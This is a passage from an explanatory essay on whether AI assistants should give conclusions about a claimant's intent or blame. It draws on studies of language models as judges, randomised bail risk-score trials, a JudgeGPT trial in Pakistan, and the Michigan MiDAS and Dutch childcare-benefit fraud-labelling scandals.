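Models also resemble the public when they judge carelessness. Legal textbooks often explain negligence with the Learned Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Lay people care more about what others normally do. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), language models did too, although the legal texts they might have memorised emphasise the formula. If most claimants at the warehouse copied their take-home pay onto the form, such a model would probably judge Ms Hale less careless for doing the same.

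Agreement with the public is some evidence that a judgment of reasonableness is right, because ordinary people's views help to set the standard of the reasonable person. But those views don't determine what a particular person knew, so Ms Hale may have misread the form even if a thousand people agree that she knew.

### Judges, students and a war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of AI with real judges is more about law than intent, but it bears directly on blame. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army that attacked civilians. The issue was whether the law required his support to have been "specifically directed" towards the crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that required this, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the others received one that did not.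 The experimenters also varied how the general was described. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran gave the same case 100 times to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. Ninety-one law students had also taken part in an earlier round. The gap was widest when precedent supported the conviction.

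| Share upholding the conviction, with precedent in favour | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

Only a handful of judges saw each version of the case, but the overall pattern is clear enough. GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The judges were swayed by it, although none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran argue that this counts against GPT-4o, since few people think law students make better judges than judges do. The argument is fair, but it assumes that the judges were competent. Three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran accept that there is "no objective standard" for saying who decided better.

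Ignoring the general's remorse was legally defensible when the question was his conviction. It may not be when the question is how much he is to blame, because a sentence can properly reflect remorse and similar facts, and a system that ignored them would leave out part of the law. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the general's reconciliation work and then dismissed it, in one answer because it "does not negate his culpability". GPT-4o was still deciding on his conviction, so this doesn't prove that it would give that work as little weight when deciding his punishment. Similarly, Ms Hale's overdue rent has almost no bearing on whether she understood the form, except as a motive, but it may well matter to whether a prosecutor should charge her.

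Newer models are inconsistent about whether sympathy for the defendant affects their decisions. Posner and Saran reran the case on several of them, and in twelve of fourteen reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent, showed no effect of sympathy and differed from the judges more than any other model. Sympathy did affect Llama 4 Scout's decisions, and it affected GPT-4.1's at one randomness setting but not at another. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, the defendant's character began to make a difference, and they report that the model then agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* man. A hearing officer cannot tell which of these tendencies produced a given answer.

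### Closer to the average than the judges are

Judgments of blame are easier to score at sentencing, where they become a number. The University of Haifa study *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who had sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that beats the judges on this measure must be closer to "any plausible ground truth".

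A model that comes closer than the typical judge to the judges' average sentence may still be further from the sentence the offender deserves, which is what matters. Suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14 years. Their average sentence is 6 years, and they are on average 3.2 years away from it. A model that answers 7 is one year away. If the offender deserves 5 years, the model is also closer to the deserved sentence, since it is 2 years out and the judges are on average 3 years out. But if he deserves 1 year, the model is 6 years out and the judges are on average only 5 years out.

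The study's argument is partly right. Whatever the right sentence is, the average of the judges' sentences can never be further from it than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This is a good reason to worry about how much a sentence depends on which judge hears the case, and a system that reliably gave the average sentence would reduce that dependence. But when all the judges err in the same direction, no errors cancel, and the average sentence is as far from the right one as the judges are on average.

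Consistency has a similar limit, since a rule that gave every violent offender seven years would be perfectly consistent. Judging culpability means distinguishing between people who did the same thing but are not equally to blame, and two cases are too few to show whether the models can do that.

Shared errors are a real possibility. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one detail at a time. Some details concerned the defendant, such as sex, ethnicity or education, and others were procedural matters unrelated to the crime, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out offences where the detail could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case. They asked 16 models for a sentence in months. Every model gave inconsistent sentences,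 and the researchers found bias across the group. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer.

The models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges also tended to be more biased. The most likely explanation is that the real sentences contain some bias, which a model that predicts them well reproduces. If so, scoring an AI by how closely it matches past decisions rewards bias that a reformer would want to remove.

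These results seem to conflict with the finding that a general's repentance did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Posner and Saran could see only whether the model upheld or reversed a conviction. A shift of a few months in a sentence is easier to detect, especially over thousands of cases.

### The better advocate

An AI adviser on intent or blame usually reads what each side has written, as well as a neutral statement of facts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much that writing matters. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models, picked because they differed in persuasiveness, wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty other models, or versions of the same models with different settings, acted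 as judges.

Advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had decided purely on the merits. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were swayed less than most judges, but even with them the strongest advocate beat the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of contests.

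Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge ought to be persuadable, since a hearing is pointless if argument changes nothing. A stronger advocate might win by raising a good point that the other side missed. To test this, they gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The gap stayed much the same for most of the judges, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as substance. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones and chooses almost at random will also look hard to persuade.

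Human judges respond to skilled advocates too, so these figures do not show that a machine is worse. The appeals also concerned points of law, and nobody had to decide what a person knew. But there is little reason to expect a model to be harder to sway when it judges what someone knew, because the same four numbers often fit two different accounts. If the agency's lawyer writes one account and Ms Hale writes the other on her day off, an assistant that concludes "she knew" may be responding partly to the lawyer's skill as a writer.

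## Do judges follow an AI's conclusion?

If an assistant tells the hearing officer that Ms Hale knew her figures were false, the effect depends on what the officer would have decided without being told. Banning such conclusions would achieve little if officials mostly ignore them, but if officials mostly adopt them, the assistant comes close to deciding the case. The best evidence concerns risk scores for bail and sentencing, because courts have used them for years and it is easy to count how many people a judge releases.

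### What risk scores change

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise the research on these scores around three questions, which they liken to the stages of testing a drug: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide differently when they have it. A score could be more accurate than every judge in a county and still have no effect there if the judges disregard it.

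On the last question they conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases. A pooled analysis of 22 studies found that courts locked up slightly fewer people after scores were introduced. But Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building a Better Lawyer* that half of those studies had a risk of bias, and that the effect was not statistically significant without them.

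Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores affected sentences, but that judges departed from them selectively, showing more leniency to young defendants and less to Black ones. The imprisonment rate did not fall, and the scores' influence shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see that decline as a reason to worry less about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In Travis County, Texas, by contrast, judges were less likely to require money bail or to jail defendants after the county began using risk scores in 2013.

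### The trial in Dane County

Before-and-after studies like these can't easily separate the effect of a score from whatever else changed at the same time, but a randomised trial can. The first such trial of a modern risk score took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes its design and early results.

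From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout of the result only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which a person must deposit to go free.

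The published results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. These rates are nearly identical because two shifts in opposite directions offset each other, according to counts in the 2024 version of a reanalysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues. Where the score recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the score recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

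Overall, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time, but the counts show that 70% is how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of influence. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in eighteen, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

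It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better, since nobody knows what a person in jail would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to work out the difference in errors with and without the printout, even though the total number of errors cannot be worked out. The cases were divided at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of those people with the printout than without it, the judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them.

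The printout made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, and so would a large language model alone. Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with riskier men.

These are interim results from one county. Both papers mostly refer to "the judge" in the singular, so the trial may largely have measured one person's habits. The trial's design could also have affected the result, since a judge who sees a score in every other case may never come to depend on it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to model how a judge's response to scores might depend on features of a trial's design, such as the share of cases that come with a score.

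### Utah, where the judge had only a file

A later trial tested the same tool in conditions closer to those of an official working through files alone. In four Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal records they chose to look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests, in which judges were randomly assigned to see the score as well or not.

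Utah's judges were much harsher than the score recommended. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, they set cash bail although it would have recommended release. That share fell to 46.1% when they had the score. The table below, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the judges' decisions matched the recommendation.

| Trial | Cases | Matched, without the score | Matched, with the score |
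|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 1,891 | 70% | 76% |
| Four Utah counties | 9,855 | 42% | 48% |

The shift was about six points in both places, although the score was harsher than the judge in Dane County and more lenient than the judges in Utah. Utah's judges heard no lawyers and had little else to read, yet they went against the score in more than half of the cases where they saw it. Nielsen and colleagues report that in a third trial, in Polk County, Iowa, the score led to more releases without money bail and more high bonds, with no matching change in reoffending.

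A six-point effect is modest, but among 1,000 arrested people it means about sixty more decisions that match the score, some of which keep a person in jail. If the advice were instead about a state of mind, such as "she knew", the same shift in either direction would be acceptable only if the advice were good, which is very hard to establish.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in a court system took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, an assistant they had built by combining a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a searchable library of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the assistant and six lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology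 and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without the assistant.

The lectures greatly increased use of the assistant. Judges who took them sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 from judges who had access but took only the general course.

Mehmood and colleagues also report that the assistant helped courts resolve more cases. Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, so they could not compare the three groups directly and instead compared districts by the share of judges who had joined the first trained class, in March 2024. In the median district that share was about 20%, and the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals did not rise. The estimate rests on a single year of data after the training and is surprisingly large. If the trained judges handled a typical share of the work and produced all of the gain,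 each resolved nearly a third more cases, though they did not report working longer hours.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted help writing it up. Some American judges also use AI this way. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has made his decision, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

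In the remaining fifth of prompts, judges gave the assistant a larger role, asking it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them. Requests to decide the case must therefore make up less than a fifth of prompts. But the share of cases in which a judge made such a request could be higher, because a judge might send twenty prompts about a case and ask for the outcome in only one.

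Training changed what judges asked the assistant to do. Judges who had taken the lectures asked more often for summaries and better wording, and less often asked open legal questions, which the lectures had warned were likely to produce invented answers. They also seem to have asked more often for help in carrying out a decision they had already made, although nobody had forbidden the other uses.

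The trial did not test conclusions about guilt or intent. Mehmood and colleagues instructed the model to help with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and neither invited nor forbade an opinion on what a defendant knew. Their results cover use, attitudes, the number of resolved cases, appeals, and the quality and bias of written judgments. Treated judges' opinions contained more text that a detection program classed as AI-generated. But the number of resolved cases would rise whether judges reached the same verdicts as before and wrote them up faster, or asked the assistant for verdicts and adopted them.

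### Conclusion or evidence?

A bar on conclusions assumes that an official who reads "she knowingly lied" will decide differently from one who reads only the facts and reasons behind that sentence. To test this, researchers could give Ms Hale's file to many hearing officers, divided at random into three groups. The first would get the file alone, the second would also get an AI's list of the relevant facts, and the third would get the file, the same list and the AI's conclusion. The difference between the second and third groups' decisions is the effect that a bar would remove. Any difference between the first and second groups would remain, because an AI could still slant its list of facts.

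No published experiment appears to have compared judges who see an AI's conclusion with judges who see only the information behind it. The bail trials can't separate the two effects, because the Dane County printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. A judge may have responded to the advice or to a past conviction that the printout made easier to notice. Mock-jury research on human experts gives some reason to expect a small difference, since jurors in Fulero and Finkel's study supplied the conclusion themselves when the expert left it out.

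The closest experiments on whether judges follow an AI's conclusion come from Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. In one, a woman had strangled her husband in his sleep, either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. Participants read that a judge favoured prison and an AI favoured a suspended sentence, or the reverse, and then gave their own view on an eight-point scale. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no difference to their answers.

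Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. The result is consistent with that, but also with participants having ignored both. No group read the case without the two recommendations, and neither the judge nor the AI gave any reasons, so the experiment cannot show how much an AI's conclusion influences people.

Mock jurors did respond to an AI's conclusion in an American malpractice experiment about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when an AI had disagreed with the radiologist, compared with 50.0% when it had agreed. A version about lung cancer showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The shift in the brain-bleed case was far larger than in the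 bail trials, but the jurors were not necessarily deferring to the AI, because a program spotting the bleed is evidence that a careful doctor could have spotted it too. When jurors also learned an error rate for the AI, 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. So people can take account of an adviser's reliability if somebody has measured it, but nobody has done so for an AI's opinions on what claimants knew.

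Nielsen and colleagues tested AI output that offers information without a verdict. They gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse with AI highlighting of the important passages, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time needed by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and adding them to the highlighting made the students slower than highlighting alone. An official might therefore lose little speed if an AI assistant could only point to the relevant pages. But the students had to find passages and judge how well the complaints were written, which is much easier than deciding what somebody knew.

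Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the passages that had most influenced each summary made them faster, but it also made them trust the summaries more. If seeing apparent support makes people more willing to accept a conclusion, an AI that shows its evidence for "she knowingly lied" could be more persuasive than one that only states it, even when the conclusion is wrong.

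### Why a written argument may have more influence than a score

Judges' record with risk scores suggests that they keep their independence, but there are several reasons to doubt that this carries over to a language model. One concerns what the judge knows and the adviser doesn't. In a study of 62 bail judges, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by making good use of details it had not considered, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges overrode it for poor reasons. For example, they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict how those people would behave.

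A bail judge can nearly always tell herself that the score has missed something, because it uses only nine facts. That is much harder with a language model that has read the whole file. If the hearing officer thinks that Ms Hale's take-home pay explains her figures, the assistant may already have noted that the two match and explained why this is unconvincing. The officer might still know something the assistant doesn't if Ms Hale spoke at the hearing and the assistant has not read a transcript.

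The two kinds of advice also differ in how much they leave the judge to decide. A judge who believes a risk score must still decide how much risk to accept and how much weight to give to the seriousness of the charge, so two judges can believe the same score and properly reach different decisions. But an official who believes an AI's statement that "she knowingly lied" has nothing more to decide on that element.

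Rejecting an AI's conclusion also takes more work when the AI has drafted the reasoning. A judge who rejects a score only has to make the other decision, while an official who rejects a page of reasoning has to find the flaw in it and write her own. If she agrees, she can paste the assistant's text into the ruling. Virginia's judges could gradually return to their old routine because the score was never part of it. By contrast, an assistant that wrote the first draft of every decision would be hard to ignore.

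Written reasons could also make bad advice easier to reject. A hearing officer can't check the reasoning behind a bare six on a six-point scale, but she can notice that the assistant has confused gross pay with net, or quoted a form that isn't in the file. Whether she does will depend on how much time she has and whether she opens the documents. It may also help if she writes down her own view before reading the assistant's, so that she has something to compare it with.

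## What happened when computers made findings of fraud?

In the trials of bail scores and JudgeGPT, a judge still made every decision. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software make tens of thousands of decisions about fraud. Fraud requires intent, so each decision settled the ultimate issue. The software was not advisory AI, because its conclusions led to penalties without any official's involvement. Its record is still relevant to whether the law should forbid such conclusions, because the state later checked them.

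### From a mismatch to a penalty

The agency's system, MiDAS, ran on "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had written. Judge David Lawson, who heard a lawsuit over it, wrote that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how the system worked.

MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and flagged any mismatch. According to the claimants' complaint, which Lawson summarised in 2018 in the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the system created some of the mismatches itself by spreading a person's income for a quarter evenly over all the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, MiDAS would show her earning $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, including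 those for which she truthfully reported no income.

The software then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which might ask whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. She had ten days to answer online, or fourteen by post. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. If she did answer, certain choices led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. Lawson wrote that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency. In Ms Hale's case, the equivalent would be to conclude that she knowingly lied just because the two figures differ.

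In the notices that followed, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had acted deliberately. It demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Someone who had received $800 too much could therefore owe $4,000. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take the money from her tax refunds and then from her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who brought the lawsuit with four other claimants, had stopped drawing benefits in 2013. Her former employer said she had left her job voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not respond, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

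Failing to answer the questionnaire is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to ignore it. Someone who no longer claims benefits has little reason to read messages from the benefits office, whether or not she once lied to it. The agency had also made silence more likely by removing a warning from the form that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

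### What the state found when it looked again

In 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and decided that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a trade-union website. That figure covers only the first batch. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the official results for the whole period.

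| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment, but the claimant had not intended fraud. In other cases, it had wrongly determined which weeks someone had worked because it relied on the employer's quarterly figures.

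These figures do not show that 85% of the people were honest, because a reversal may mean only that the file contained no proof of intent. The 15% of findings that survived are not evidence of skill either, because a system that cannot tell a lie from a mistake will still be right about as often as the people it accuses happen to be lying. The investigators' work may not fully explain the lower figure in the second row, since the cases that reached them may have been more suspicious to begin with.

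### How the lawsuits ended

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. To settle an early federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. It later refunded more than $20.8 million.

Claimants also sued the agency in state court for violating their right to due process, which includes a fair chance to be heard before the state takes their property. The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and three months after the ruling the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to give their side (Michigan Public, 2023), about 3,000 people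 in all (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did worse. Lawson refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023 the federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (available on FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The court reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and had several levels of appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier decision had clearly established that this process was inadequate. Claims against two of the companies behind the system were still pending.

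### The Dutch label

Dutch officials used rules of thumb to do much of what Michigan had done with software. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit and later reclaims any excess. For years it reclaimed the whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or a parental contribution not paid in full. Parents who could not repay could ask for a personal payment plan, but the authority refused if it thought the debt was due to intent or gross negligence (*opzet of grove schuld*).

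The label covered almost every grade of guilty mind. The Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), a report by the Dutch government's auditors, gives the definitions. Intent included knowingly accepting a considerable chance of breaking the rules, which the Model Penal Code would call recklessness. Gross negligence included culpable carelessness by someone who could reasonably have understood that she might be overpaid, so Ms Hale's sincere misreading of a form might qualify. The label marked a person as a fraudster, although the auditors noted that she need not have committed fraud.

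Staff at the authority's collection centre applied it. Snel, the minister then responsible, told parliament in 2019 that their instructions were to assess all the circumstances of each case. But to keep the workload manageable, the centre assessed only people whose debts exceeded a threshold, which kept changing. In February 2016 managers trying to clear a backlog told staff to assume that anyone who owed more than a certain sum was to blame, without any investigation. The rules for a parent with a single childcare debt of €4,000 and no earlier finding against her show the effect.

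| Period in 2016 | Rule for childcare debts | Result for a €4,000 debt |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January to 4 February | Assess anyone owing over €1,500 | Staff assess whether she is to blame |
| 5 to 9 February | Assess anyone owing over €5,000 for a year | Personal plan |
| 10 to 22 February | Label anyone owing over €3,000 for a year | Labelled without assessment |
| From 23 February | Assess anyone owing over €10,000 for a year | Personal plan |

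The auditors found that staff labelled about 990 people during the twelve days or so that the third rule lasted. For about 920 of them, the only reason on file was a reference to the managers' decision. The ministers responsible told parliament that this "should never have happened", in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021).

The size of a debt is weak evidence of intent. The benefit rises as income falls, so the poorest parents generally had the largest debts and were the most likely to cross the threshold.

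### What the label cost families

Under a personal plan, a mother who owed €12,000 and could spare €50 a month would pay €1,200 over two years. The authority would then stop actively pursuing the rest, though for three more years it could deduct what she still owed from certain refunds and back payments. With the label, she would have to pay €500 a month for 24 months. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and in principle it never stopped collecting. Officials warned Snel in 2018 that labelled people might live at welfare level for many years. The label could also block their access to debt relief.

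The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("unprecedented injustice"), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, describes these consequences. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019, and when the government checked a sample, it found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes labels whose reasons were not properly recorded or explained to the parents, as well as those where intent or gross negligence was not evident. Like Michigan's 85%, it measures how often the state lacked grounds for its accusation, not how many parents were honest.

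The inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Under political pressure to fight fraud, officials had come to treat almost any mistake as fraud. The government had rejected a hardship clause when it designed the benefits system, arguing in effect that the department had to work like a machine. A later, broader inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), again found that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters.

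The tax authority also used a risk-classification model to help choose whose claims to check, but the model did not apply the label. The 2020 inquiry did not cover risk profiles, and the data protection authority investigated how officials had used nationality in selecting people. The model and the label could still affect the same family, since a parent whom the model picked out was more likely to end up with a debt and need a payment plan.

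One Dutch program did pass judgment on people's conduct. From March 2015 the collection centre used software to answer debt counsellors who were trying to arrange a settlement for someone with several creditors. If the debt exceeded a threshold, or the file contained a note of fraud, the program automatically sent a letter refusing to cooperate on the grounds that the person had acted culpably or not in good faith. By 2021 the authority was examining about 400,000 of the program's letters, not all of which were refusals.

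### Evidence and the right to object

Neither system required anyone to look for evidence of what the claimant was thinking. In Michigan a missed deadline could substitute for that evidence, and in the Netherlands, for those twelve days, the amount owed substituted for it. The West Virginia hearing officer in the food-benefits case described earlier also ruled against a woman who did not attend her hearing, but he had her signed forms and records from several sources, and he had to find clear and convincing evidence of intent.

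Michigan's claimants could ask the agency to reconsider a fraud finding, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. But the agency's figures imply that people appealed only about one finding in fourteen, and that the agency later reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal, some when the state took their tax refund. The appeals court relied on the levels of review open to the four claimants before it, but for most people the right to appeal did not correct the error.

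Dutch parents usually knew about their debts, but in February 2016 those who were refused a payment plan were given no reasons, so they had nothing to rebut. If the program had rejected a settlement, parents and their debt counsellors had to ask for a review. The courts gave little help with the debt itself, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit.

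### Would a ban have prevented the harm?

Michigan arguably had a ban already. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that federal rules required a full investigation before any finding of fraud, and that the finding "may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. A second ruling by Lawson in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (Eastern District of Michigan, 2021) describes the exchange. An explicit ban would have removed the director's defence, as long as it was not limited to AI. The companies sued in *Cahoo* argued that automated fraud findings were a "myth" because MiDAS used no artificial intelligence.

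Even a well-worded ban on machine findings of fraud would have left the logic trees in place for staff to follow. Michelle Davison, one of Cahoo's co-plaintiffs, testified that she had moved house before the agency posted her a questionnaire. She later gave the agency her new address, but it never resent the form. It found that she had committed fraud and took her tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017. Employees' names appear beside every step of her file but one. A ban on conclusions by machines would not have helped her, because the employees were applying the rule that no answer meant fraud.

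But it would probably have spared many others, because automation made the rule so easy to apply. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The agency's consultants had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh, and had urged the agency to change this attitude. Staff with those doubts would have found it hard to accuse so many people.

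The consultants had proposed that the system recommend a decision and an examiner review it, rather than full automation. Any disagreement would have gone to a manager for approval. This would have been advisory AI, and it would have made it easier for examiners to agree with the system than to disagree. A ban on AI stating conclusions about intent would have prevented that design and the resulting pressure on examiners to agree.

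In the Netherlands a ban would have stopped the program from telling debt counsellors that their clients had acted in bad faith, but it would not have prevented the 920 labels, which staff applied by following a rule about money. Both countries eventually changed the grounds required for an accusation of fraud. Since November 2019 the Dutch authority has cited intent or gross negligence to refuse new requests for personal plans only where there is a fine for serious misconduct or a prosecution. Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. It is less clear whether that law would stop an official from treating a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire together as proof.

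Unlike MiDAS, a current language model could read the explanations that claimants could write on the questionnaire. If Ms Hale wrote that she had reported what reached her bank account, the model could compare that with her payslips. But if the rule still treated a missed deadline as proof of intent, the system would make the same wrong findings, and the model would only add written reasons for them.

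## Do the reasons for restricting experts apply to a machine?

Michigan's rule treating a failure to answer as fraud would have produced false findings whether a person or a machine applied it. A bar on AI's conclusions needs a reason that concerns the adviser rather than the rule, and lawyers have developed many such reasons in their long argument over human experts. Critics thought most of them weak when the adviser was a psychiatrist. Some are stronger when the adviser is a machine, and others are weaker.

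### Taking over the decision

Judges used to object that a witness who answers the ultimate question usurps the jury's role. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence, called this "empty rhetoric" because jurors can reject any opinion they hear. Goldstein agrees, and lists three checks on an expert: the jurors' scepticism, cross-examination and the other side's expert. He found little empirical support for the fear that juries defer too readily to experts.

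Wigmore's answer works for a witness in open court but not for an AI that a hearing officer consults in private, because the AI escapes most of the checks on Goldstein's list. When she asks the assistant about Ms Hale the evening before the hearing, nobody cross-examines it or argues the opposite, so only her own scepticism remains. Her duty to give reasons for her ruling is also less of a safeguard if the assistant can write them for her, although that duty and her experience of many such cases might seem to mean that she needs protection even less than a jury does.

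That is mainly an objection to privacy. If the hearing officer showed Ms Hale the assistant's answer, she could reply that all four figures match her take-home pay. She could also ask the same adviser the same question again without it remembering its first answer, which nobody can do with a psychiatrist. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) did this with 500 hard questions drawn from cases that had split the judges. Each question ran to five paragraphs and had two possible winners, and the researchers put it to each model 20 times on settings that should make answers repeatable. Leading models sometimes named one party and sometimes the other. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that this happened on up to half of the questions for some models, and reviews evidence that slight changes of wording can produce markedly different legal answers. A report that Ms Hale lied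 is much less convincing if the system reached that answer in only 13 of 20 runs.

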